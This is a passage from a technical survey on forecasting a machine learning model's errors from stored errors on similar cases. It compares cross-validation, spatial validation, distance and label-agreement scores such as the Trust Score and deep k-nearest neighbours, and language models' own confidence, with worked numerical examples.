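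Lahlou and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier networks that learned to predict a model's loss from its training errors. A developer can keep training cases in the record by logging their errors during training, before the network has fitted them. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) lists a nearest-neighbour method of this kind, loss trajectory analysis for uncertainty (LTAU). Errors logged this way reflect how hard a case was to learn, so the developer would still need to check their scale against some held-out errors.

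### Errors on cases outside the training data

The simplest remedy is to store errors from a held-out set. A developer with 10,000 labelled photographs trains on 8,000, runs the finished model on the other 2,000 and stores the errors it makes on them. These errors come from the same model that goes into use. However, the 2,000 held-out labels do nothing to improve the model, and if its error rate is 1%, they yield only about 20 errors.

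Cross-validation gives an error for every labelled case. In five-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the photographs into five parts and trains five models, each on a different four of the parts. The error stored for each photograph comes from the one model that didn't train on it. The developer then trains a sixth model on all 10,000 photographs and puts it into use. This model can learn from every label, but the stored errors come from the five earlier models, which had a fifth less data, so they usually overstate the sixth model's errors a little. Where errors depend on chance events in training, such as the network's random starting values, the earlier models may also have made errors on different photographs from those the sixth model gets wrong.

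How the developer divides the data also affects the recorded errors. Successive frames from one car journey are nearly identical, so if some are in the training parts and others in the test part, the recorded errors will be too low. Keeping each journey in a single part avoids this. Lahlou and colleagues held out whole classes in an experiment with photographs of ten classes. They trained each of five models on eight classes and recorded its errors on the other two. This method is suitable for forecasting errors on unfamiliar inputs, but it would overstate the errors on familiar ones.

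Leave-one-out is cross-validation with as many parts as cases. Each model is trained on all but one photograph, so it is nearly the same as the final model, but 10,000 photographs require 10,000 training runs. In linear regression, the leverage formula gives the same errors from a single run. Near-duplicates are an even bigger problem here, since all of a photograph's near-duplicates stay in the training data.

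Errors logged after deployment come from the model whose errors are being predicted, on the inputs it receives in use. Someone has to check each answer, unless the correct answer becomes known anyway, as it does for a weather forecast. Lahlou and colleagues apply the same principle to a model that keeps learning. After training on 500 cases, the model predicts the 501st, and they record its error before adding that case to the training data. Each recorded error therefore comes from a slightly different version of the model.

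| Source of errors | Cost in labels | Extra training runs | Model described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out set | Labels kept out of training | None | The one in use |
| K-fold cross-validation | None | K | K models with less data |
| Leave-one-out | None | One per case, or none for linear regression | Models lacking one case each |
| Deployment log | One check per entry, unless the truth arrives anyway | None | The version in use at the time |

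### Estimating error at chosen places

Even held-out cases can come from places other than those where the error needs to be known. For example, weather stations may cluster around cities, while a forecaster needs the error on an even grid or at one airport. Burt, Shen and Broderick (2024), in *Consistent Validation for Predictive Methods in Spatial Settings*, study how to estimate a model's average error at chosen target sites from validation data collected elsewhere. They compute the equal-weight local error estimate at each target site, then average over the sites.

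They assume that:

- the error measure lies between 0 and a known maximum $\Delta$;
- nobody used the validation answers to build the model;
- the answer at a site depends on its location, the inputs there and independent random noise, in the same way at validation and target sites;
- the expected error $e(s)$ can't change too fast with distance, so that $|e(s) - e(s')| \le L\,d(s,s')$ for some constant $L$.

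The last assumption is locality of error in an exact form.

Burt and colleagues then set a minimum standard. As validation sites become denser throughout a region, the estimate should converge to the true average error at the target sites. Ordinary held-out validation fails this test because it averages over all validation sites regardless of where the targets are, so it gives the same estimate for a sheltered valley as for an exposed coast.

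A single nearest neighbour fails because of noise. With only one target site, the estimate depends on one observation, and more data brings that observation closer without making it less noisy.

Burt and colleagues prove that every rule that sets k only from the size of the record fails for some arrangement of sites. The noise never averages out if k stays below a fixed limit, but if k grows without limit, validation sites may accumulate around the target so slowly that the neighbourhood keeps including distant ones. For example, the common rule $k = \sqrt{n}$ uses 100 neighbours from a record of 10,000 cases, whether 1,000 of those cases are close to the query case or only five.

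Their alternative depends on where the sites are. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|R - \hat R_k| \;\le\; L\rho_k + \Delta\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}\;\lVert w \rVert_2 ,$$

where $R$ is the true average error over the target sites and $\hat R_k$ is the estimate. The distance $\rho_k$ is the largest from any target site to its k-th neighbour, and $w$ lists the weight of each validation case in the estimate. The first term limits the bias from distant neighbours, and the second limits the noise.

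For a single target site, $\lVert w \rVert_2 = 1/\sqrt{k}$. With right-or-wrong errors and 95% confidence, the noise term is $1.36/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.43 for ten neighbours and 0.14 for 100. The noise term is also 0.14 for an average over 100 target sites that each have a different single neighbour. Forecasting the error at one target site is therefore much harder than forecasting the average error over many.

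Burt and colleagues compute the bound for k = 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keep the k with the lowest value. Since $L$ is usually unknown, they set it to 1. They prove that the resulting estimator meets their standard when the region is a unit cube and $\delta$ shrinks as the sites fill it. With a finite record, setting $L$ to 1 matters because measuring distance in different units would change k, and the expression is no longer a bound if the true $L$ is larger than 1.

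The inequality holds for any distance metric, so it could apply to distances between embeddings too. But a classifier's expected error jumps at its decision boundary, which violates the last assumption, and in 20 dimensions a guarantee about the limit is of little use for a record of realistic size. The standard also doesn't cover predictions far from all the data.

The experiments mostly turned out as the theory predicts:

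- **Flat prices.** A model trained on sales outside London had to predict prices in London. Of about 52,700 validation sales, 60% were outside London, and held-out validation substantially underestimated the error. The single neighbour and the adaptive k both did reasonably well, because the 1,000 target sales were spread over London.
- **Wind speed at Chicago's O'Hare airport.** Held-out validation had a large bias and the single neighbour a high variance. The adaptive k did well on both counts.
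- **Air temperature in five American cities.** Using partly simulated answers, so that they knew the true error, Burt and colleagues found that held-out validation was usually slightly better than the adaptive k. Its bias was small and it averaged over all 3,211 validation observations.

With the real temperatures, where the true errors are unknown, the choice of estimator affected which of two prediction methods looked better. Held-out validation estimated their errors at 0.83 and 0.90 °C, and the adaptive k gave 0.53 and 0.61 °C. The single neighbour gave 0.61 and 0.44 °C, which reversed the order.

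### Training a second model on the record

Instead of looking up similar cases, a developer can train a second model to predict the recorded error. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicts a weighted average of the errors in its training data. In effect, it also estimates error from similar cases, but it learns from the errors which features determine similarity, so it can ignore features unrelated to failure. A lookup can't do that, but it needs no training, can use a new entry immediately, and can show the cases behind each forecast.

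#### Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction

In DEUP, Lahlou and colleagues train the second model on pairs of inputs and out-of-sample errors. If they have an estimate of the noise in the answers, they subtract it to get the excess error. The second model's inputs can include the case itself, the density of training data around it, and the variance from a separate uncertainty model.

DEUP was tested on an image classifier trained on ten classes of object and then shown photographs of house numbers. DEUP's forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.426 with the classifier's loss, compared with 0.381 for an ensemble of five networks and 0.287 for dropout, which measures how much predictions vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off. DEUP and the ensemble tied at telling house numbers from the familiar objects, each with an AUROC of 0.933. Training DEUP takes about as much computation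 as training the ensemble.

A correlation of 0.43 is better than it sounds, because even perfect uncertainty estimates correlate only modestly with individual errors, as *Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines* also points out.

The result most relevant to neighbour methods comes from removing some of the error predictor's inputs. With only the image as input, its correlation was 0.352, below the 0.378 that variance reached without an error predictor. Adding the image to density and variance lowered the correlation from 0.419 to 0.382. In this test, then, a case's position among the images was less useful than the more general measures, density and variance. However, the test images were very unlike the training data, and knowledge of particular past failures should help least with such images.

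#### The UNIQUE error models

*UNIQUE* (2024) introduced a software toolkit for comparing uncertainty measures in drug discovery, on the grounds that no measure is reliable across all datasets and tasks. The toolkit can also train a random forest or a sparse linear regression to predict the original model's absolute, squared or signed error, according to Novartis' *Error Models*, part of its documentation. The inputs are the original model's prediction and its uncertainty measures, with or without the original features. The toolkit fits these error models on the original model's training cases as well as separate calibration cases. If the original model nearly memorizes its training data, this would mix near-zero errors with realistic ones.

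In *Uncertainty Quantification in Molecular Machine Learning for Property Predictions under Data Shifts*, Parrondo, Lanini and Rodriguez Perez (2026) used the toolkit on models that predict how the body absorbs and processes drugs. Chemical distance to the training data and measures from the model seemed to capture complementary aspects of uncertainty. Error models that combined them gave better uncertainty estimates and still performed well under several types and degrees of change in the data.

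#### Performance prediction under simulated drift

In *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance* (2021), Elder, Arnold and colleagues estimated a classifier's accuracy on a batch of unlabelled cases. They labelled each case in a test set by whether the classifier had been right, trained a second model to predict that label, and averaged its predicted probabilities of a right answer over the batch. This estimate can be badly wrong when the new cases differ from the test set, so they trained another model to predict how far off it would be.

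That third model needs examples of change, or drift. Elder and colleagues made them by splitting a dataset on one feature, for instance at a certain age, and drawing the test set and the new batch from the two sides in different proportions. They generated up to 300 such scenarios for each of 15 datasets and always tested on a dataset the third model had not trained on.

They scored the intervals with a penalty for being too narrow or too wide. Across four performance predictors, the third model's penalty was 1.24 to 1.46, compared with 1.67 to 1.86 for the best simpler methods. (One published figure of 1.13 for a simpler method looks like a misprint for 2.13.) On a second kind of drift, made by removing the cases nearest to or furthest from a random point, its penalty was 0.97 to 1.14, compared with 1.14 to 1.29 for the best simpler methods. The most useful single group of inputs came from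 models trained to distinguish the test set from the new batch. Both kinds of drift were made by resampling existing data, so these results don't cover changes in the right answers.

Neither Lahlou and colleagues nor Elder and colleagues compared their predictors with a plain neighbour average on the same record. *The Routing Plateau* made such a comparison for language models and found almost no advantage from training.

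### Wrong labels and varying answers

If a stored label is wrong, the recorded error may be wrong too. Heid, McGill and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Uncertainty in Machine Learning for Chemistry*, point out that noisy test labels can make a model look worse than it is. With two classes, if the true error rate is $p$ and a share $\eta$ of labels is wrong at random, the recorded error rate is

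$$q = p(1-\eta) + (1-p)\eta = p + \eta(1-2p).$$

If 5% of labels are wrong, the pedestrian model's recorded error rate stays at 0.50 at night but rises from 0.01 to 0.06 during the day. About 40 of the roughly 48 recorded daytime errors would be labelling mistakes. Wrong labels therefore distort the recorded error rate most where the model is most accurate, and a neighbourhood with one or two recorded errors may contain no real ones.

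If $\eta$ is known and the same everywhere, solving the equation for $p$ corrects the estimate. In practice, labellers make more mistakes on difficult cases. A labeller may miss the same pedestrian in the dark that the model missed, and the record then shows a success. Rechecking only the recorded errors would remove the false alarms but leave these hidden failures, so a developer should also recheck a random sample of successes.

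Variation in the right answers also inflates the recorded squared errors. Lahlou and colleagues suggest estimating this noise variance from repeated measurements of the same case, such as those biologists get by running an experiment several times, and subtracting it from the squared errors.

The model's own answers can vary too. A language model that picks its words partly at random may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Suppose the chance of a wrong answer averages $p$ over the neighbourhood but differs between questions with variance $v$. With $m$ answers to each of k neighbouring questions, the variance of the local estimate is

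$$\frac{1}{k}\left(v + \frac{p(1-p)-v}{m}\right).$$

Suppose the model's mean error rate is $p = 0.3$ and the variance in error rate between questions is $v = 0.05$. With ten neighbouring questions, storing ten answers per question instead of one cuts the standard error of the estimated error rate from 0.14 to 0.08. If the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, repeated answers add no information, and only more questions reduce the standard error.

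### Selective labelling

Organisations often check only the predictions that look suspicious. Suppose a model makes predictions for 1,000 similar photographs, and 100 of those predictions look suspicious because the model's confidence was low. If 40 of the suspicious predictions and 18 of the other 900 are wrong, the true error rate is 5.8%, but reviewers who check only the suspicious ones will record a rate of 40%.

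A small random sample of the rest makes the record usable. If reviewers also check 5% of the unsuspicious photographs, they should expect to examine 45 and find about 0.9 errors. The raw error rate among all checked photographs is still 28%, but counting each of those 45 photographs 20 times, to represent the ones nobody checked, gives an estimate of $(40 + 0.9 \times 20)/1000$, or 5.8%. This weighting can't correct for cases that had no chance of being checked. The estimate is also noisy, because one more error in the sample adds two percentage points.

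Local estimates are partly protected from bias in which cases get checked. If the chance of a check depends only on where a case lies in the embedding, checked and unchecked cases at the same point have the same expected error, and selection only makes some regions sparser. Burt and colleagues' adaptive k addresses this uneven density. But if cases are checked because the model's confidence is low, and the embedding doesn't reflect confidence, a high-confidence query case will get mostly low-confidence neighbours and its predicted error will be far too high.

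Selecting cases by outcome is even worse. Users who complain about wrong answers rarely report right ones. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, so the model's predictions determine which of its errors the bank can record.

### Stale records

A record of past errors describes one version of a model on one range of inputs. Retraining can make the record out of date, especially if the developer adds the recorded failures to the training data. The stored errors then overstate the new version's error on similar cases. Testing the new version on the recorded cases would understate that error, because the new version was trained on them.

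A record of a model's errors is easy to update for a new version if the stored cases stayed out of training. The right answers remain valid, so the developer only has to run the new version on the stored inputs and replace the old errors with the new ones. The record must therefore contain the inputs and right answers as well as the errors. Updating it takes more work when a person must grade each answer, as with essays or long explanations.

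DEUP is designed for repeated retraining. Its error predictor receives the density and variance measures, which change with the training data, so it can learn that a poorly covered case tends to have a large error whichever version of the model is in use. Lahlou and colleagues found in tests with repeated retraining that the input alone was not enough for reliable forecasts. A neighbour lookup that uses only position in an embedding has the same weakness.

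A developer who can't regrade everything can regrade a random sample to test how far the old errors still apply. Suppose the old and new versions are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases. If they share 60 of those errors, the new version is wrong on 60% of the cases that the old one got wrong and on about 4% of the others. If they share only 10, both figures are 10%, and knowing whether the old version got a case wrong doesn't help predict whether the new one will.

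Local estimates can stay accurate through more change than this comparison suggests. Two versions of a model might fail on different night photographs but each fail on half of them, so an average over neighbouring night photographs would still be correct. The better test is to compute local estimates from the old version's errors and score them against the new version's errors in the sample.

When a car maker starts selling in a snowier country, its model's inputs change. The old entries remain correct, but few of them resemble the new cases. Guarantees that assume exchangeability, meaning that stored and new cases could be swapped without changing the statistics, no longer apply. If the right answers also change, as they do for questions about who holds a public office, the developer has to relabel or delete the old entries.

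## Distance, label agreement and the model's own confidence as rival signals

An error record takes work to build and keep current. Many neighbour methods don't need one because they never check whether the model was right on the neighbours. Some measure only the distance to the neighbours, while others compare the neighbours' correct labels with the model's prediction for the query case. Both kinds compete with the model's own confidence, which can be used without any neighbours. For a classifier, confidence is usually the highest probability the model gives to any class.

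### Distance to the nearest known cases

The simplest distance score is the average distance from the query case to its k neighbours:

$$D_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(x)} d(x, x_i).$$

A large distance suggests that the training data didn't prepare the model for this case. Training cases can serve as the neighbours, since the distance doesn't depend on the model's errors on them. To forecast error from distance, a developer has to check on held-out cases how often the model is wrong at each distance.

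In *Prediction Confidence from Neighbors*, Philipsen and Moeslund (2020) tested distance as a signal of error as part of a project to automate slaughterhouse work. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, on three-dimensional scans. Its reconstruction error on new scans rose with the distance to the nearest training scan. They showed this only in plots, and an autoencoder is a favourable choice for this test because it usually reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly, whereas a classifier can still label an unfamiliar picture correctly.

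### Agreement with the neighbours' right answers

The simplest agreement score is the share of neighbours whose right answer $y_i$ differs from the model's prediction $f(x)$ for the query case:

$$A_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(x)} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i \neq f(x)\,].$$

The local error estimate uses $f(x_i)$, the model's prediction for the neighbour, instead of $f(x)$, so the two scores are identical whenever the model gives every neighbour the same answer as the query case.

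#### The Trust Score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, built a ratio of distances from the same idea. The calculation has four steps:

1. Within each class, find the distance from each training case to its tenth-nearest neighbour, and drop the share $\alpha$ of cases for which it is largest.
2. Measure the distance from the query case to the nearest remaining case of the predicted class.
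3. Measure the distance to the nearest remaining case of any other class.
4. Divide the distance to the other class by the distance to the predicted class.

If $H_c$ is the set of remaining cases in class $c$, the score is

$$T(x) = \frac{\min_{c \neq f(x)} d(x, H_c)}{d(x, H_{f(x)})}.$$

Suppose the model answers "pedestrian", the nearest pedestrian photograph is at distance 2 and the nearest photograph without one is at distance 3. The Trust Score is then 3/2, or 1.5. If the distances were swapped, it would be 2/3, or about 0.67. A score below 1 means that the nearest remaining case is not in the predicted class. Dropping isolated cases in the first step keeps a single mislabelled photograph from making a distance misleadingly short.

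Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough data and well-behaved classes, a high Trust Score means that the model agrees with the best possible classifier and a low one means that it disagrees. They point out that this isn't the same as predicting errors. If the right answer varies so much in some region that even the best classifier is wrong 40% of the time, a model that agrees with it there has a high Trust Score and is also wrong 40% of the time.

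In tests on five standard datasets with few features, the Trust Score identified both correct and incorrect predictions better than the classifier's own confidence did. With a digit classifier, this advantage shrank as training raised the classifier's accuracy. On larger image collections, with distances measured in the networks' late layers, the score offered little or no improvement over confidence. The Trust Score paper describes the result on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, as essentially negative.

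#### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer produces its own list of numbers. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, look for the image's neighbours in every layer. They reason that when a network misclassifies an image, some layer must have moved it away from images of the right class and towards images of the wrong one, so the neighbours' labels should change from layer to layer.

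For each possible answer $j$, the method counts the neighbours in all layers whose label is not $j$:

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} \left|\{\, i \in N_k^{\lambda}(x) : y_i \neq j \,\}\right|,$$

where $N_k^{\lambda}(x)$ is the set of neighbours in layer $\lambda$. It then compares this count with the counts for a calibration set of held-out cases, each scored with its right label. The share of calibration cases with a count at least as high is the p-value of answer $j$. The method predicts the answer with the highest p-value and calls that p-value the credibility of the prediction. It also reports a confidence, which is 1 minus the second-highest p-value.

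Suppose a network has three layers and k is 75, the value Papernot and McDaniel used. A photograph then has 225 neighbours. If 195 of them show a pedestrian, the number of neighbours that disagree with the label is 30 for "pedestrian" and 195 for "no pedestrian". If 60 of 750 calibration cases have a count of at least 30 and three have a count of at least 195, the p-values are 0.08 and 0.004. The method predicts "pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.996 but a credibility of only 0.08.

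A credibility of 8% means that in 8% of ordinary cases, at least as many neighbours disagreed with the correct label, not that the prediction has an 8% chance of being right. This may be why, on ordinary test images, the network's probabilities followed its accuracy more closely than credibility did. Papernot and McDaniel put more weight on unusual images, which they had distorted or taken from unknown classes. On these, average credibility was below 10%, while the network's confidence was between 20% and 50%. The evidence therefore supports the method more as a test of unfamiliarity than as a forecast of error.

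### Cases that separate the signals

The three constructed cases below each have ten neighbours, and in each of them a different signal reveals the problem.

| Query case | Distance to neighbours | Neighbours with a different right answer | Model's error rate on neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance question among hundreds like it | Short | About 75% | 90% |
| Street in a blizzard, unlike any stored photograph | Very long | 0% | 0% |
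| Ordinary street photograph altered to fool the model | Short | 100% | 0% |

The insurance question is multiple choice with four lettered options, and a language model gets nearly all similar insurance questions wrong. Distance doesn't reveal this, because the record contains many similar questions. Label agreement doesn't reveal it either, because the right letter varies at random between questions. About three in four neighbours therefore have a different right letter from the one the model chose, however good it is at the subject. Only the recorded errors show that the model is bad at insurance. For free-form answers, label agreement often makes no sense, since two similar questions can have entirely different right answers.

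This failure of label agreement depends on the random letters. If the model always answered "no pedestrian" to a dense group of night photographs that all showed pedestrians, the neighbours' labels would reveal the problem as clearly as their errors.

For the blizzard photograph, the nearest stored cases are pale daytime photographs of empty streets. The model was right on all of them and now gives the same answer, so neither their labels nor its past errors suggest a mistake. The Trust Score has the same weakness because it is a ratio of two distances, so distances of 20 and 30 give the same score, 1.5, as distances of 2 and 3. Only the distance itself shows that the neighbours are poor evidence, although it doesn't show whether the model is wrong.

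Label agreement is the useful signal for the altered photograph, because the model was right on ten similar pictures of pedestrians but predicts "no pedestrian" for this one. The signal only works if the photograph still has those pictures as neighbours after the alteration. The alteration may change the model's embedding of the photograph as well as its prediction, which is a reason to look at embeddings from early layers too.

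A local error estimate can partly account for distance if the neighbours are given Gaussian weights and their total weight replaces k in the shrinkage formula. With a base error rate of 0.10 and a prior weight of $m = 10$, ten correct neighbours at distance 0.5 lower the estimate to 0.05. At distance 4 they have almost no weight, and the estimate stays at 0.10, which is probably still too low for an unfamiliar input such as a blizzard. If a model tends to fail more on unfamiliar inputs, the error estimate needs distance as a separate predictor, as in DEUP.

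### How well distance works

#### Estimating accuracy after the inputs change

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the right answer for any given input the same. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, estimated how accurate image classifiers would be on a shifted, unlabelled batch. They started from an existing method that uses only the model's confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation images below it equals the model's error rate on the validation set, then counts every new image below the threshold as an error.

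They added a distance check. For each new image, they computed $D_k(x)$ with 25 neighbours from the training data, using embeddings from just before the classifier's output layer. If the average distance exceeded the 99th percentile for validation images, they counted the prediction as wrong, whatever the model's confidence. A second version set a separate distance limit for each predicted class. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for five of the shifts.

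| Change in the images | Confidence only | With one distance limit | With a limit per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs to sketches (ImageNet) | 6.05 | 4.75 | 3.28 |
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 49.52 | 17.41 | 15.96 |
| Photographs to paintings, sketches and cartoons | 45.98 | 26.25 | 26.21 |
| Small photographs with added corruption | 1.20 | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| Wildlife cameras at new locations | 7.15 | 7.92 | 9.13 |

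Across all tasks, the version with a separate limit for each class cut the gap by a median of 30%. When the confidence thresholds were also set separately for each class, the reduction was 13%. The check made the estimates worse for the wildlife cameras, a result that Roschewitz and Glocker attribute to species missing from the validation data.

These results show that distance adds something to confidence when estimating average accuracy. They are weaker evidence about individual cases, because a check's mistakes can cancel out across a batch. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 images. A check that flags 50 of those errors and 50 correct predictions gives the right accuracy but misjudges 100 images. The method also assumes that every distant prediction is wrong, so it will underestimate the accuracy of a model that works well in new conditions. Roschewitz and Glocker prefer that mistake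 to overconfidence, since a low estimate prompts someone to investigate.

#### Embedding Density

Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, tested distance on individual images. Their method, Embedding Density, accepts a classifier's prediction if at least $N$ training images lie within cosine distance $L$ of the new image. They took the embeddings from a separate network and tuned $N$ and $L$ on labelled images.

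They measured how much accuracy rose as the system refused to classify more images, as a share of the largest possible rise. With the best embedding, their largest classifier achieved 45% of the possible gain on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection meant to resemble the original test images. On ObjectNet, whose images differ more from the originals and where the classifier was right only 27% of the time, it achieved 21%, and the result varied widely between subsets of classes.

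Kazanskii and Kasianov also compared distance with scores computed from classifiers' outputs, but on the different task of distinguishing new collections from the original ImageNet. For ObjectNet, distance had an AUROC of 0.85 and the best output-based score reached 0.90. For ImageNet-V2, every method was close to chance, and distance had an AUROC of 0.59.

Distance barely separated ImageNet-V2 images from the original ImageNet images, yet refusing to classify the most distant images raised accuracy considerably. A signal can therefore be poor at detecting a new dataset and still be useful for finding errors. But the comparison with output-based scores covered only the detection task, so it doesn't show whether distance would find errors better than confidence.

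#### Machine translation

In *Quality Estimation with k-nearest Neighbors and Automatic Evaluation for Model-specific Quality Estimation*, Dinh, Palzer and Niehues (2024) compared distance, agreement and a translation system's own probabilities on the same output. They ran the system through its training translations and stored its internal representation of every token (a word or part of a word). For each token in a new translation, they found the nearest stored tokens, then averaged the token scores over the sentence.

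The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between each signal's ranking of English–German translations and the ranking by an automatic scorer that also had human reference translations. One translation system was trained only on transcripts of TED talks, and the other was trained on other text first and then on the transcripts.

| Signal | Talks only, tested on talks | Talks only, tested on other text | Further-trained, tested on talks | Further-trained, tested on other text |
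|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 0.535 | 0.525 | 0.462 | 0.423 |
| Distance to nearest stored token | 0.650 | 0.623 | 0.575 | 0.438 |
| Neighbours matching the output token | 0.489 | 0.497 | 0.410 | 0.348 |
| Separately trained quality estimator | 0.773 | 0.793 | 0.705 | 0.771 |

Distance did better than the model's own probability, while agreement did worse. The advantage of distance almost disappeared when the further-trained system translated other kinds of text. Its store contained only the talks, so a long distance didn't mean that the system's training data had nothing similar.

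The examples in the store had to be representative of what the model had learned. With only a fifth of the talks in the store, the correlation on the first test was still 0.620. A store about as large as the full set of talks, but made from European Parliament proceedings, gave a correlation of only 0.546, about the same as the model's own probability gave.

The quality estimator was best in every column. It had learned from human ratings of translations, which are a kind of error record, although it is also a large language model. Dinh and colleagues combined the neighbour scores with each other but not with the model's probability, so it isn't clear how much information distance adds to that probability.

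### Does past error add anything to confidence?

Confidence comes with the prediction, at little or no extra cost. A local error estimate is worth the trouble of keeping a record only if it improves on the forecast a developer could make from confidence alone. One way to find out is to fit

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{error}) = a + b\,\operatorname{logit}(1 - c(x)) + g\,\operatorname{logit}(\tilde e(x)),$$

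where $c(x)$ is the model's confidence, $\tilde e(x)$ is the local estimate after shrinkage and $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln(p/(1-p))$. The developer fits this with and without the last term on held-out cases, leaving each case out of its own neighbourhood, and compares the two forecasts on fresh cases. Shrinkage is necessary because the logit of a raw estimate of 0 or 1 is infinite.

Whether the pedestrian model's past errors add anything to its confidence depends on how that confidence varies. If it is 0.99 by day and 0.50 at night, it already matches the true accuracy, and the night neighbours add nothing. If it is 0.95 for every photograph, it can't rank the failures, and all the useful information comes from the record of past errors.

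A simpler version corrects the model's confidence by the amount of overconfidence among the neighbours:

$$\hat e_{\text{adj}}(x) = 1 - c(x) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(x)} \bigl(e_i - (1 - c(x_i))\bigr).$$

Suppose the model's confidence on a query case is 0.9, and it was wrong on three of the case's ten neighbours. If its average confidence on the neighbours was also 0.9, we would expect one error instead of three, so the forecast probability of error rises from 0.10 to 0.30. If its average confidence on them was 0.7, we would expect three errors, so the forecast stays at 0.10, although the neighbours' error rate alone would give 0.30.

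#### Image classifiers

An image classifier's own confidence is a strong rival signal for predicting its errors. In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues tested methods from several research fields on the same task of detecting a classifier's failures, and the classifier's highest class probability did best overall. The other methods included versions of dropout that average 50 predictions, and ConfidNet, an added network that learns to estimate the probability the classifier gives to the right class. The test images included tissue slides from different hospitals, wildlife photographs, and small pictures with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths.

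This is a warning against assuming that a more elaborate signal will be better, but it doesn't test a neighbour average over held-out errors. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) learns a trust score from the classifier's output and the query case's similarity to its nearest neighbours in each class. On credit-card default data, this score was generally lower than the classifier's own confidence for misclassified cases, with the largest reductions in dense regions. That suggests neighbours can correct confident mistakes, but the method used the neighbours' labels rather than the model's record on them, so it doesn't test an average of held-out errors either.

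#### Language models

Recent language models' stated confidence leaves more room for improvement as a predictor of their errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on a narrow task about authors' ages. For Claude Fable 5, the correlation between stated confidence and correctness was only 0.12. The correlation was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o, which were more confident on average when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 gave almost the same confidence every time, about 88 out of 100. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) likewise found no clear difference between models' confidence in their correct and incorrect answers. The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in one presented as the user's.

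Few studies directly test whether neighbours' errors improve on confidence. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It asked one language model, the judge, to estimate the probability that another model's answer was right. In one version, the judge's prompt also contained the five most similar stored questions, with the other model's answers and whether each was right. The questions came from MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions. The table shows the judges' AUROC for two models.

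| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller judge, no neighbours | 0.805 | 0.738 |
| Smaller judge, five neighbours | 0.785 | 0.726 |
| Qwen3-32B, no neighbours | 0.833 | 0.725 |
| Qwen3-32B, five neighbours | 0.862 | 0.796 |

Including the neighbours helped the larger judge and slightly hurt the smaller one. Even the improvement is hard to attribute to the recorded errors, because the prompt also contained whole questions and answers, which may have taught the judge something about the subject that helped it check the new answer. Testing the judge on the same five questions without the outcomes would separate these explanations. The baseline was also the judge's confidence in the answer, not the confidence of the model that gave it.

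Xiao and colleagues found stronger evidence for using a record when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the right and wrong answers of eight language models. The trained model reached an AUROC of 0.890 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.865 for Gemma 3 27B. For the much larger Llama 3 70B, its AUROC on MMLU was 0.265 higher than that of Llama's own confidence. At a permitted error rate of 5%, its forecasts allowed 30% more coverage.

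One paper concludes that language models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. Llama 3 70B, trained to predict from a question alone whether it would answer correctly, was right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5 72B, trained to predict whether Llama would answer correctly, was right 78.2% of the time. But Llama 3 70B answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would do about as well. The similar accuracies are therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge.

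The trained model's success shows that past outcomes can contain information missing from a model's own confidence. It could learn what matters for correctness from thousands of examples, whereas a neighbour average depends on a distance that someone chose beforehand. Combining that average with the answering model's own confidence, using the same record and test cases, would show how much of the gain remains without training.

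## Whether similarity in an embedding matches a model's errors

Neighbours' errors can only improve on the model's own confidence if the model errs alike on neighbouring cases. Here are two questions for a language model:

- A shop has 12 crates and sells 5. How many are left?
- A shop has 12 crates and sells all but 5. How many are left?

Suppose the model answers 7 to both questions, which is right for the first and wrong for the second. Almost any text embedding would place them close together because they have the same subject and nearly the same words. If each were the other's nearest neighbour, using only that neighbour to predict whether the model answered correctly would give the wrong prediction both times.

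### Why similar cases can have different outcomes

Text embedding networks learn to place passages used in similar contexts close together. That training does little to teach them to separate "sells 5" from "sells all but 5". But a model's errors may depend on a negation, the length of the question, the number of reasoning steps, or a cue that happened to accompany the right answer in training.

A model can also fail for the same reason on questions that are far apart in an embedding. For example, a model that loses track after four steps of reasoning will fail on a long question about train timetables and on a long question about inheritance law. An embedding that reflects subject matter places each among easier questions on its own subject, so neither gets a high local error estimate.

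In *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions*, Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer (2026) give a clear example of embedding similarity reflecting wording more than meaning. They wrote five correct statements about the work done by a Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine, each in different words. For each statement, they added three variants that kept almost the same wording but contained one mistake. The first variant used Celsius instead of absolute temperatures, the second turned a ratio upside down, and the third confused the work with the rejected heat. They embedded all 20 statements with a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

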